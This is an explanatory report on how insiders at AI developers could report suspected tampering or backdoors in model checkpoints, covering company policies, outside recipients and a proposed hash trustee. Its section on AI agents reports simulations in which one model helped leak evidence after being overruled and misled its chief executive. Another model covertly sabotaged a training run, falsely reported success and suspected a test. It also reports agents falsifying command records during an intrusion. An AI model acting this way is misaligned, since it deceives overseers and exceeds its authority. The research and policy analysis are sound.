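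Companies with more internal reports later had fewer lawsuits and government fines. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Internal Whistleblowing’s Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018) gives effect sizes from an earlier version of the study. Companies whose use of their internal reporting system was one standard deviation higher had 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits and paid 20.4% less in settlements over three years. One standard deviation is roughly the gap between an average company and one that uses its system more than five-sixths of the others do.

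One explanation is that managers fix the problems they hear about. Another is that well-run companies both encourage reports and get sued less, in which case adding a hotline to a badly run company would achieve little. The study cannot rule out the second explanation, but it is evidence against the fear that a large number of reports means a company is in unusual trouble.

### Legal protection for reporting only inside

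Paul Somers, a vice president at the property company Digital Realty, told senior managers about suspected breaches of securities law. The company fired him before he had told the SEC. He sued under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which forbids retaliation against whistleblowers, and lost. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court held unanimously that this protection covers only people who have reported to the SEC.

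An employee who reports only internally can still use Sarbanes-Oxley, but its terms are worse than Dodd-Frank's. Under Sarbanes-Oxley, the employee must first complain to the Labor Department, usually within 180 days. Under Dodd-Frank, an employee can go directly to federal court, has at least three years to do so, and can win double back pay.

The ruling conflicts with how whistleblowers tend to behave. The SEC pays rewards for tips that lead to large penalties. By its count in the late 2010s, about 80% of recipients who had worked for the company they reported had first raised the problem there, or had known that a superior was already aware of it. Most of them therefore went without Dodd-Frank's protection for a time, while the people they had told could retaliate.

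That 80% is weak evidence of how well internal reporting works, because the rewards go to people who kept going after their companies did not fix the problem. If a company fixes a problem promptly, the employee usually has no reason to go to the SEC, and someone who gives up after a first rebuff never reports to it.

Reporting to the SEC and the company on the same day would avoid the gap, which is another reason to tell several parties at once. But both statutes protect reports about securities violations or certain frauds, not about unsafe products in general. The engineer would need to reasonably believe, for example, that the company was telling investors nobody could alter its models without approval while knowing that somebody had.

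### What carries over to a tampered model

Cooper could show that WorldCom's entries were wrong because accounting standards specify how to treat line costs. Bobbitt and KPMG could check her claim against the same standards without trusting her. No standard specifies what a model's weights should be. The engineer's strongest finding, that the release file is not the one the training team recorded, is a little like a ledger that does not balance. But there is nothing comparable to check a suspected hidden loyalty against.

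Fraud also leaves records in more places than sabotage of a model does. Banks, suppliers and auditors keep their own accounts of what a company paid, so a finance chief who edits the ledger cannot edit those too. The only records of a training run may be on the company's own machines, controlled by people who could have altered the run. Signed checkpoints held by an outsider would provide some independent record of it.

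Model integrity also mostly lacks the institutions that support financial reporting. According to GAO, public companies must assess their financial controls every year, and all but some smaller and newer firms must have an outside auditor attest to the assessment. Someone outside the company therefore checks regularly, and section 10A requires them to report likely illegal acts. The SEC has accountants who understand the report and powers to act on it. Legislators have modelled some AI bills on financial law, but copying its protection for employees would not create auditors or an expert regulator.

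Some of the procedures need no new institution. The engineer can add an independent director, if the company has one, to the first recipients and ask that nobody who trained, approved or guarded the checkpoint lead the investigation. Lay's choice of Vinson & Elkins shows why that request belongs in the first report, before anyone appoints the reviewers. An AI company's board could also copy Soltes and send its own hotline a fictional report of sabotage to find out who reads it and how quickly.

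Section 10A's deadlines are also worth borrowing. The engineer could ask the release manager to confirm within one business day that the launch is on hold, and arrange in advance for the outside recipient to contact the independent director directly if no confirmation comes. A compromised release manager could then delay the report by a day, but could not stop it by doing nothing.

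## Reporting channels inside AI companies

An engineer who suspects sabotage would probably look up the company's reporting procedure before writing to anyone. OpenAI has published its whole policy, and Anthropic has published the part that covers breaches of its safety framework. Employees can report anonymously under both, but company staff read the report first and decide where it goes next.

### OpenAI's policy, step by step

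If the engineer works at OpenAI, the mismatched hash and the deleted entry could count as either misconduct or an AI safety concern. OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy, whose latest known version is dated 12 January 2026, separates the two. Misconduct includes breaking the law or company policy, for example by bypassing access controls. An AI safety concern is a good-faith worry that a model could harm customers or society, perhaps because of a gap in the launch process.

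Whether a report is labeled as misconduct or a safety concern matters because only misconduct leads to a formal investigation. For a safety concern, the compliance team and subject experts check whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. They can close the matter if they conclude that it is a business decision and suitable people are involved. An executive who had ordered the tampering could tell the compliance team that the late change was deliberate and approved, and nobody would have to compare the checkpoints.

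A carefully worded report that notes a mismatch and accuses nobody looks like a safety concern, or like something too vague to investigate. The engineer can keep the neutral wording and add that the facts point to a possible breach of security policy by an unknown person.

OpenAI accepts reports of misconduct through managers, Compliance, HR, Legal, Global Security Investigations, and the Integrity Line, which takes anonymous spoken or written reports. Once someone has submitted a report, a compromised recipient could stop it at almost every stage.

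| Stage | What OpenAI promises | How a compromised recipient could stop the report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First contact | Anyone who can't resolve the concern passes it on | A manager declares it resolved, or a security investigator warns a colleague |
| Anonymous report | Compliance manages the Integrity Line | Compliance calls the report too vague, or a safety concern |
| Assignment | The report goes to the right team after a check for conflicts of interest | The check clears the culprit's team because the report names no suspect |
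| Fact-finding | An investigator gathers documents and interviews those involved | The investigator leaves out the one log that matters, or an interview tips off the culprit |
| Outcome | The investigator agrees the outcome with "the appropriate manager" | That manager is the culprit or answers to the culprit |
| Board | The Audit Committee may hear of serious allegations | Staff decide that the allegation isn't serious enough |

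OpenAI doesn't state who carries out the conflict check, or who takes over if the conflict is within Compliance.

OpenAI aims to acknowledge a report of misconduct within two business days and, barring unusual circumstances, to give an update within 30 days. An engineer who reported on day 3 might not get that update until day 33, which is 19 days after the release on day 14. For a safety concern, OpenAI promises only to follow up once the review ends. Neither procedure pauses a release during the review.

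The engineer can't count on reaching the directors either. Compliance may send a safety concern to senior leaders, an internal Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee, but it doesn't have to. In a survey for the *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which the non-profit Future of Life Institute grades AI companies, OpenAI answered that employees can report to a board member or committee, but the policy's list of recipients includes neither.

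AIWI published a preliminary assessment of the policy on 27 January 2026. It found that OpenAI had at least partly addressed 8 of the 13 recommendations AIWI had made about the 2024 version, including 3 of the 5 it considered critical. AIWI called the policy the most comprehensive at any frontier AI company, but found that it had no separate route for reports about senior leaders, no appeal process and no commitment to the monthly updates that California law requires. OpenAI may do some of these things without writing them down, but an employee deciding whether to trust the channel cannot know whether it does.

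### Anthropic's narrower policy

Anthropic's published policy covers breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safety and security measures its models need. AIWI stresses that this is not a complete whistleblowing policy, because Anthropic handles other misconduct under unpublished internal rules. An engineer at Anthropic would first have to decide whether the suspected tampering breaches the scaling policy. If someone used a stolen login to alter the weights, that probably points to a breach of Anthropic's security commitments. If an executive slipped a political slant into the training data, that might breach only the unpublished rules.

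Anthropic employees can report anonymously through NAVEX, a hotline provider. They can use a personal device and log in later to read replies. When Anthropic first published its reporting policy, reports went by default to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the scaling policy. A compromised officer could have buried a report or passed it to the culprit.

In 2024 Anthropic promised to create a way to send reports about the officer's own conduct to one or more directors. That helps only employees who already suspect the officer. In the invented case, the officer would still read the report first.

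Anthropic revised the policy in February 2026, and the Future of Life Institute says it assessed version 3.3, dated 24 March. Anthropic told the institute that the revision added reporting channels and a way to ask informally whether something breaches the scaling policy. Asking informally is less daunting than filing a report, but it can tip off the culprit just as easily.

The institute gave Anthropic no points for acknowledging reports within seven days, giving feedback within three months or allowing appeals. Without deadlines, an employee who hears nothing can't tell whether the investigation is slow or someone has suppressed the report.

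### What Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have published

None of these three companies had published a full whistleblowing policy by June 2026, when the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence. Google's public code of conduct, which covers Google DeepMind, describes reporting channels and forbids retaliation. In an earlier survey for the institute's winter 2025 index, Google described much stronger internal rules. It said that it acknowledges reports within 7 days, gives updates within 30 and reaches an outcome within 90, and that employees may go to regulators if it misses a deadline. Google reported no changes in 2026. Outsiders can't check these claims while the rules remain private.

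Meta summarises its whistleblower policy in its code of conduct. It is also developing a procedure for reporting catastrophic risks and breaches of its AI safety framework. These reports would eventually go to an internal governance team, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk. This should get them senior attention, but if one of those officials had planted a backdoor, a report about it would go to the person responsible.

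xAI has stated publicly that employees can raise imminent threats to public safety with government agencies. It told the institute in 2025 that its compliance or legal department oversees internal reports and that employees can report anonymously. It had no deadlines, and its policy specified no technical measures to protect a reporter's identity. The company that has twice blamed insiders for changing its chatbot's instructions therefore has the weakest known channel of the five.

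### How the policies score

The institute scored each company's rules from 0 to 10 on 29 criteria. It took these mainly from an international standard for whistleblowing systems, guidelines from the International Chamber of Commerce and the EU Whistleblower Directive, and added some specific to AI. It relied on public documents and the companies' survey answers, and gave a zero wherever it found no information. Seven outside experts then graded each company's governance as a whole, taking into account its legal structure and how it had treated past critics.

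| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average for the whistleblowing policy | 5.7 | 5.4 | 5.6 | 4.7 | 1.0 |
| Separate channel for reports about senior executives | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Impartial person or department to receive reports | 5 | 3 | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| Independent investigators with enough expertise | 10 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 3 |
| Acknowledgement within seven days | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
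| Right of appeal | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Experts' grade for governance | B | C | C− | D+ | F |

Some individual ratings are doubtful. OpenAI received 10 for a separate executive channel that AIWI could not find in the company's policy. It also received 0 for two-way anonymous communication, which the Integrity Line provides. Google received 0 for acknowledging reports within seven days, although it had told the institute that it does.

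Changing one of OpenAI's channel ratings from 0 to 10 would raise its average by about 0.25, which is most of its gap with Anthropic. The order of the top three companies therefore means little. xAI is too far behind for a few wrong ratings to explain the difference, though it didn't answer the 2026 survey and lost points for missing information.

A company with a good written policy can also be hostile to critics. Meta's average rose from 2.2 in the Future of Life Institute's winter ratings to 4.7 in the summer. Meanwhile, former director Sarah Wynn-Williams faced a $50,000 fine each time she disparaged the company, under an arbitration order that Meta had obtained. The institute concluded that this enforcement undermined Meta's reasonable policy scores.

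### What anonymity can and cannot hide

OpenAI promises that it can't see the technical data that would identify someone who uses the Integrity Line anonymously, but it may still be able to work out who could have written the message. Compliance can ask questions through the service, and the reporter can choose whether to answer.

Suppose 40 people can open the release file, 12 of them can also read the training log, and three did both this week. Anyone with the report and the access records can narrow the reporter down to those three people. If one of them recently asked the storage team to keep the files, the reporter is easy to guess.

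The engineer in the invented case made that request. An anonymous report might hide the engineer's identity from HR, but probably not from a security team member who can read access records.

The people handling the report can make the reporter harder to identify. For example, Compliance could order a comparison of every checkpoint awaiting release, so that the inquiry doesn't point to one file. The reporter could also leave out the exact time of the check and the command used, and give those details only to a lawyer or a trusted investigator. However, a report with fewer details is easier to dismiss.

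OpenAI's EU appendix addresses part of this problem. It forbids sharing information from which someone could directly or indirectly deduce a reporter's identity, unless the reporter consents or the law requires it. This rule would cover the time of the hash check if it pointed to one person. OpenAI makes no such explicit promise to employees elsewhere.

Anonymity can also weaken a later claim of retaliation, because the company can say it didn't know who made the report. AIWI cites research finding that people who reported internally account for over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. Most whistleblowers report internally first, so this figure doesn't show that internal reporting is more dangerous than going outside the company. Still, given how many retaliation cases involve internal reports, an engineer who expects to be identified anyway may be safer with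 a signed, dated report than with an anonymous one.

### AI agents as reporters

AI agents now do much of the coding at frontier developers, so one of them might have noticed the deleted log entry before the engineer did. The essay *AIs as Whistleblowers* proposes that companies give agents access to reporting channels and train them to use those channels.

In one example, an AI agent working on a training pipeline discovers that an outside account can open unreleased checkpoints. The agent traces this access to the employee who gave it the task, and finds that the same person has switched off alerts about unauthorised access. The agent reports the evidence internally without telling that employee.

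The essay's main argument is that employees may lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot misconduct as agents take over more research. Agents also don't risk their careers by reporting. Instead of using a reporting channel, an agent could tell the employee it works for, but that fails if the employee is the culprit or might accidentally warn the culprit. Automated monitoring might catch the same misconduct, though the people who run it could be compromised too.

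False alarms could make AI agents' reports of misconduct useless. Suppose a company's agents carry out 50,000 tasks a day and wrongly report misconduct in 0.1% of them. Reviewers would receive 1,500 false reports a month and could easily overlook a genuine one. Cutting the error rate to 0.001% would leave 15 false reports a month, which a small team could investigate.

The essay suggests that agents look for innocent explanations first. For example, if an agent notices that someone has removed three tests from a safety evaluation, it should check whether senior engineers approved the removal and whether better tests replaced the old ones. These checks are much like the engineer's quiet checks.

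A culprit could also plant evidence that leads agents to report an innocent colleague. If agents keep private notes about suspicious users, a misaligned agent could use them to plan misconduct. The essay proposes hiding these notes from the user but letting reviewers and monitoring systems see them. This protects against a misaligned agent only if the reviewers and monitors are trustworthy.

Agents may also exceed what anyone authorised. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) tested frontier models for such behaviour in simulated workplaces. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *‘This is AI out of control’* (2026) describes a simulation in which Claude Opus 4.5 worked as an assistant called Atlas in a fictional Anthropic safety team. Atlas's instructions included doing the right thing even when that was hard.

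Atlas found conflicting results in a safety test of a model Anthropic planned to release. It raised them with colleagues and then emailed a simulated version of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who replied that he had reviewed the evidence and decided to proceed. Atlas told him it respected his decision but then tried to alert outside researchers. When that failed, it gave the evidence to a junior employee, coached her on whistleblowing and helped her leak it.

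The simulated chief executive was effectively a compromised recipient, and a human engineer in the same position might also have reported outside the company. Lynch acknowledged that the model may have acted ethically but still called it "AI out of control", because nobody had told it to leak anything or to coach an employee. It was hard to say who was accountable for the leak. The chief executive could also have had good reasons that weren't in the files, and the model misled him about what it would do next.

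Maury Shenk, who runs another AI alignment company, told the Bureau that researchers can design such scenarios to produce a particular outcome. Lynch and colleagues say they deliberately searched for failures, so the simulations show that a model can behave this way but not how often it would in a real company.

In another of their simulations, Gemini 3.1 Pro was a research agent on a fictional Google DeepMind project, and it objected to a training run that would remove some of a model's internal representations. The project lead overruled it and restricted its posting rights. In one run of the simulation, the agent then secretly zeroed out the data that specified what to remove, so the training appeared to work but removed nothing. It reported that the training had succeeded, and admitted the change only after the project lead asked whether its summary had left out any local changes.

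Gemini 3.1 Pro tampered covertly in 11 of 20 runs and intervened openly in another eight. Kimi K2.6 acted covertly once in 20 runs, and the remaining ten models never did so in 200 runs. Gemini also wrote in 12 runs that it might be in a test, so it could behave differently in a real project. Still, an agent that complained through the proper channel sabotaged the work when it was overruled. A company can't assume that an agent willing to report misconduct can be trusted with the training pipeline.

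According to the Claude Opus 4.7 system card quoted in the essay, Anthropic treats whistleblowing by its own models as unintended behaviour and recommends against giving them powerful tools in settings where they might find evidence of serious wrongdoing. A frontier developer can hardly follow that advice in its own research, because its agents need both the tools and access to records that might contain such evidence.

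A more practical rule would let agents file reports internally but give them no way to contact outsiders. That would prevent leaks like the one Atlas helped with, as long as the restriction held. But if a compromised executive controlled the internal channel, an agent's report would fail the same way an employee's would.

### What a channel for this problem needs

A channel for reporting tampering has to work before anyone knows who the culprit is, so recusal should be automatic and based on access. Once a report identifies a checkpoint, the system should exclude from handling it anyone who trained, approved or guarded the checkpoint, and anyone who could edit the relevant logs. This could exclude most of the people who understand the evidence, so the company would need to arrange access to outside experts in advance.

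Two people should receive every report at the same time, and neither should be able to close it alone. In the earlier model, a single internal reader acts on a report 43% of the time. Adding a second internal reader raises this to 63%. If the second reader is instead an outsider whom management can't dismiss, and is just as likely to act, it rises to 74%. The risk of a tip-off rises from 28% to 35% with either second reader, so the outsider is clearly better.

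The second reader could be an independent director or someone appointed by an outside body such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Suspected tampering is a narrow subject, so it should produce few enough reports for a director to read, whereas directors don't have time to read every complaint about a manager. The software can send the second reader a copy automatically, so that no employee has to decide whether the allegation is serious enough to pass on. Reports from AI agents could go through a human reviewer first until the company has measured the agents' false-alarm rate, provided the second reader can see what the reviewer rejected.

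The channel also needs a way to delay a release. If someone files a credible report about a release candidate, the company could hold the launch for two days while someone compares the checkpoints. A malicious employee could abuse this rule to delay a rival team's model, but a short hold does far less harm than releasing a backdoor. The company could also require some evidence, such as a mismatched hash, before delaying a launch.

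Companies have reasons for handling reports centrally. OpenAI argues that safety concerns often require a lot of context and are best discussed by the teams involved. When a concern needs escalating, Compliance can track it, find suitable experts and make sure somebody replies. In an announcement accompanying the policy, OpenAI (2026) also cites national security as a reason to keep trade secrets confidential.

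The Information's *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy* reports that AI companies have cited trade secrets when lobbying against whistleblower protection laws. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* says executives also fear their companies could become unmanageable.

These are good reasons to have one team track reports and to limit how many people read them, but they don't justify letting that team decide alone whether the board hears about suspected tampering. A director already has a duty to protect the company's secrets, and a second reader adds much less risk of a leak than an employee who gives up on the internal channel and goes to a journalist.

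An engineer whose company has no such channel can still use the ordinary one. The engineer could file a report with Compliance a few minutes after contacting the release manager, the training lead and the outsider. Compliance might be compromised, but it would not be the only recipient, and the evidence would already be as safe as the engineer can make it. The filing would also create a dated record that the company received the report.

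## Trustees, evaluators and other outside recipients

The engineer plans to tell the release manager and the training lead, but still needs an outsider whom no executive can dismiss. Ideally, that person could keep the report from the suspects, examine the checkpoint and stop the release. No outside recipient today can clearly do all three.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

At Anthropic, one possible outside recipient is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has five trustees. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the Trust holds a special class of stock that lets it elect and remove some of the company's directors. The number of directors it can elect and remove grows with time and fundraising, and should reach a majority of the board by 2027. Anthropic says the trustees advise the board and senior leaders, have no financial stake in the company, and choose new trustees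 in consultation with it. They also receive advance notice of certain major board actions, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023).

These are powers over directors. The published terms don't let the trustees question staff, inspect a model checkpoint or delay a launch, and they describe no channel for employee reports. A trustee who received the engineer's letter could press the directors to act, and the Trust could eventually replace a director who refused. But the model ships in eleven days, so in practice the Trust could do little more than try to persuade the directors.

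*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* points to another weakness, which is that a large enough majority of stockholders can change the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. An executive accused of tampering would struggle to assemble that majority quickly or quietly. The bigger problem for the engineer is that the trustees can't examine the evidence themselves.

### The OpenAI Foundation

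The non-profit OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI and appoints the company's directors. The Foundation's board includes the Safety and Security Committee, to which Compliance may refer safety concerns. Under commitments that OpenAI made to the attorneys general of California and Delaware in October 2025, the committee can require safety measures and halt a model's release. This authority makes the committee the most useful outside recipient for an engineer at OpenAI.

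The committee is not fully separate from the company, though. When OpenAI made those commitments, its chief executive, Sam Altman, and most of the Foundation's other directors also sat on the company's board. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, attended only as an observer. If the report might implicate a director on both boards, the engineer's lawyer could write to the chair alone and ask who else will see the letter.

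### Lawyers, ombudspersons and monitors

The engineer's own lawyer must keep the engineer's secrets and can write to a director without naming the client. The lawyer can't inspect company systems or order anyone to do anything.

A board can also hire independent counsel, a law firm that has not worked for the company's management. These lawyers can examine whatever the board makes staff hand over, but their client is still the company. AIWI found that OpenAI's policy doesn't rule out using legal privilege to withhold discussions of a report or investigation. An engineer who sues for retaliation after being fired might therefore be unable to obtain the findings that would help prove the case.

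An ombudsperson is a neutral adviser, usually paid by the organisation, who hears concerns informally and explains the options. The profession's standards require confidentiality unless someone is in imminent danger of serious harm, but a court may still order disclosure. In *Carman v. McDonnell Douglas* (1997), a US appeals court refused to treat conversations with a corporate ombudsman as privileged. Ombudspersons normally don't investigate, and they don't accept reports on the company's behalf. Talking to one therefore doesn't start any deadline or prove that the company knew of the problem.

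A monitor is an outsider that a court or legal settlement places in a company after misconduct. The company usually pays the monitor but can't dismiss them. The order or settlement sets what the monitor may inspect, and the monitor generally reports problems rather than giving orders. A judge appointed Michael Bromwich to monitor Apple in 2013 after finding that it had conspired to fix e-book prices. Apple objected to his bill of $138,432 for the first two weeks and asked the courts to remove him, but they refused.

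A monitor can thus remain in place even if management is hostile, though this has drawbacks. But the engineer can report to one only if the company is already under an order that covers model security. A monitor appointed over a privacy violation might have no authority to open a model checkpoint.

### METR's investigation at OpenAI

Evaluators understand models better than most lawyers or directors do. OpenAI let three outsiders investigate its agents' behaviour after the agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Two worked for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and the third was chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) sets out what the investigators could and couldn't do.

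| | What OpenAI provided | What limited the investigators |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time | Six days on site over three visits | The original plan was two days |
| Messages | About 1.2 million entries from the agents' message board | No direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure |
| Transcripts | About 1,300, including the agents' raw reasoning | OpenAI assembled the datasets |
| Models | GPT-5.6 Sol for analysis, with free use worth about $400,000 | No access to the internal model behind about 95% of the activity |
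| Staff | Detailed conversations with nine researchers | OpenAI's own inquiry was still under way |
| Questions | Seven, including one that OpenAI added | Nothing on safeguards, the extent of the breach or OpenAI's response |
| Publication | The right to describe the terms and flag important redactions | OpenAI could remove other non-public information |

The investigators took no payment beyond the free computing. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack, mostly to learn how an automated scorer worked. At least 7% of the transcripts contained command records that agents had falsified. The falsifications the investigators found were small, obvious tests, but the investigators couldn't rule out subtler ones.

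They also checked whether OpenAI had given them enough material. They drew 100 random messages from the board, looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one, and concluded that the agents in their dataset accounted for well over 95% of the board's activity. This method works for widespread behaviour but would almost certainly miss one deleted log entry. The board held about 63,000 ordinary messages, so a random sample of 100 has a 0.16% chance of including any particular one.

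For the first two visits, the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of intrusion. On the third, they received 1,196, chosen through a broader search for agents that had used the board. Wijk and colleagues say they substantially revised their report after each return visit. An evaluator who had stopped after two days would have understood much less about the incident.

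The investigators also had so much material that they had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. It often adopted the viewpoint of the agents whose transcripts it was reading, and the investigators couldn't rule out that it had lied. In the invented case, an evaluator should avoid reading the logs with any model that the culprit might have altered.

On the LessWrong forum, one commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* complained that the team was too small and its scope too narrow. Another replied that OpenAI had at least let the investigators return twice when their first access proved insufficient. A separate comment argued that the investigation was not independent at all, because OpenAI could redact the report and refuse future access. The published findings are embarrassing enough to be evidence against a whitewash.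 But the investigators were allowed to study what agents did, not whether OpenAI's staff had acted properly, which an investigation of an insider would have to establish.

### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

OpenAI fired three safety researchers around the start of October 2026: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the investigation, and Balesni had also worked on the incident. Wang was a programme manager on the safety team. The case did not involve tampering, and none of the three is known to have reported sabotage.

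OpenAI said that the safety researchers it fired had mishandled sensitive information outside its established procedures. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company described a pattern of misconduct involving several violations. OpenAI did not connect the dismissals to METR or to Hugging Face. In a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026), the company referred to "a thorough investigation". ABC News reported that OpenAI also said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The company has not published the details.

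The researchers deny misconduct, and each describes a different dispute. Korbak says the company told him verbally, not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, which Korbak wrote with Wang and Balesni, says that OpenAI was still developing its rules during the investigation and that he tried to follow them as they stood.

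Balesni had been asking several companies to commit to keeping their models' reasoning open to monitoring. According to the letter, he coordinated this work with board members and senior executives and kept his managers informed. In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), Balesni says the company told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations.

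Wang says the reason given to her was that she had accessed an executive's email. By her account, she had received that access for recruiting, and the IT department had not removed it when she asked. She also says she told the executive within minutes of accidentally opening a sensitive message.

All three deny leaking material for an article in The Information about how hard OpenAI's newest models are to monitor. They also mention rumours about a shared board-level memo, which they say OpenAI never raised with them.

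Koch, who leads AIWI, and two co-authors argue that OpenAI promised to share information with evaluators and then reportedly fired people for doing so. Their argument depends on the researchers' account, and Koch campaigns for whistleblowers. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that twenty House Democrats also wrote to Altman asking him to protect whistleblowers. Their letter adds no evidence about what happened.

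The two accounts may partly agree on the facts. OpenAI may have fired Korbak because it thought his communications with METR broke its information rules, while he may have thought they were part of his assignment. Written authorisation specifying what he could share, and with whom, might have settled the matter. The letter asks OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations.

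The engineer in the invented case would be in a weaker position than Korbak because nobody has assigned the engineer to speak to an evaluator. The trade-secret immunity covers disclosures to lawyers and government officials, but not to evaluators. Asking for written permission could also tip off the culprit. The engineer should therefore ask an independent director to bring in an evaluator, rather than send the first report to one directly.

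### Evaluators working inside OpenAI

In November 2026 OpenAI announced pilot assessments by Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce (OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Altman had earlier endorsed giving independent evaluators access like an employee's. The safety researchers interviewed for NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) said the programme fell far short of such access. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agreed but welcomed the pilots because nobody had forced OpenAI to run them.

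Transluce, a non-profit research lab, has six weeks, starting in early December, to review OpenAI's tests for behaviour such as deception. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the lab takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and must approve the staff involved. Transluce can request more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it.

Apollo Research's team of six has four months to find out whether models try to subvert their own alignment or that of their successors, a task closer to the invented case. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), the team can publicly explain the limits on its work. The team could help if an AI agent altered the checkpoint, but its task doesn't include investigating a human culprit.

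Transluce can bypass management, but only as a last step. It must first take disputes about access or redactions to its contact at OpenAI, and can then escalate them to executives and the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee. If that isn't enough, it can approach the committee directly. The committee will also receive Transluce's unredacted findings, but Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If that rule covers release candidates, Transluce could warn the committee about a candidate before launch, but not the public.

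### Asking an expert through Third Opinion

Before writing to a director, the engineer may want to ask independent experts whether the evidence is as suspicious as it looks. One way to do this without revealing confidential information is through Third Opinion, AIWI's anonymous question service. It runs on a secure platform, and the engineer helps choose the experts.

The engineer could ask, "If a model file changes after training and someone deletes the log of a short run, how often is the cause a badly recorded fix?" The question leaves out the company, the model, the release date and the account name. The answer could matter a great deal, because the estimated probability of sabotage fell from 50% to 9% in the earlier example when innocent fixes were assumed to leave both signs often. An expert who had worked at several developers could probably estimate this better than the engineer.

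An outside expert can't see the file or verify the engineer's story, so they can only say what usually causes such signs. Even a careful question may reveal the company if only one developer is about to release a model. The expert might also have friends at the company. To limit these risks, the engineer should ask about the general pattern and check an expert's past employers before choosing them.

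### Choosing the first outsider

| Outside recipient | Who appoints or pays | Can it keep the report from management? | Can it examine the checkpoint? | Can it stop the release? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's Trust | Existing trustees choose new ones | No published promise | No | Only through the directors |
| OpenAI Foundation's safety committee | The Foundation's board | No published promise | Through the company | Yes |
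| The engineer's lawyer | The engineer, or the lawyer works for free | Yes | No | No |
| Independent counsel | The board chooses and the company pays | Yes, if the board agrees | If the board orders it | No |
| Ombudsperson | Usually the company | Usually | No | No |
| Monitor | A court or settlement, and the company pays | Depends on the order | If the order covers it | Usually only through a court or agency |
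| Evaluator | The company invites it; METR and Transluce took no fee | No general promise to employees | If the company agrees | No |
| Third Opinion expert | The insider has a say | Yes, if the question is vague enough | No | No |

The lawyer is the safest first contact, but the engineer also needs somebody who can act. At OpenAI, the lawyer could write to the chair of the Safety and Security Committee when the engineer tells the release manager. At Anthropic, a director elected by the Trust would be a better choice than the Trust itself, because directors can question executives and demand records.

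The letter should ask for a hold on the release, an independent comparison of the checkpoints, and a promise not to give management the engineer's name. The lawyer can leave out the account name in the deleted log entry until the director agrees to these terms. If the company has no independent directors, the engineer may have to use a government channel instead.

### A standing trustee for checkpoint records

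All these recipients learn of the problem only after somebody reports it. METR's proposal for independent investigations, described in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, also begins after an incident. A standing trustee would instead hold records that a culprit couldn't change, and could delay a release when the records didn't match. It might work as follows:

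1. When training ends, two employees approve the checkpoint. The company signs its hash and sends it to the trustee.
2. The trustee adds the hash to a permanent record and returns a signed receipt.
3. If staff later change the weights, they register the new file in the same way and give a reason.
4. Before launch, the company submits the hash of the release file. If it doesn't match the latest registered hash, the launch waits for up to two days while someone compares the files.

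In the invented case, the trustee would have noticed the mismatch even if the engineer had not. The culprit could have registered the altered file as a late fix, but that would have required a second person's approval and left a record outside the company.

Like any hash check, this system wouldn't catch poisoned data. A dishonest company could also submit the original file's hash and then serve customers the altered file. The trustee would therefore need to check the machines that run the released model.

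The trustee could needlessly delay many launches. The earlier example assumed that 10% of untouched release candidates and half of sabotaged ones showed a mismatch. If 1% of candidates were sabotaged, the trustee would cause about 20 needless holds for every sabotaged model it stopped. If only 0.1% were sabotaged, it would cause about 200, or up to 400 days of delay in total across those launches. Registering late fixes properly would prevent many of these holds. If it cut mismatches among untouched candidates to 1%, needless holds would fall from about 20 to 2 in the first case and from about 200 to 20 in the second.

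A trustee that stored only hashes would be a poor target for anyone trying to steal weights. Spies could still learn from its records how many models a company was preparing and when it planned to release them. They might also corrupt the records to block a competitor's launch. The signed receipts would let the company prove that someone had changed a record, and several trustees could each keep a copy. The trustee shouldn't store the weights themselves, because although this would make later investigations easier, it would give spies another place to steal them from.

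The trustee's independence would depend on who paid it. If one company funded the trustee and could replace it each year, the trustee would have a reason to approve questionable launches. Several developers could instead pay into a common fund, appoint the trustee for a fixed term, and remove it only for serious misconduct. That would weaken any one company's influence, though the developers could still agree on someone lenient.

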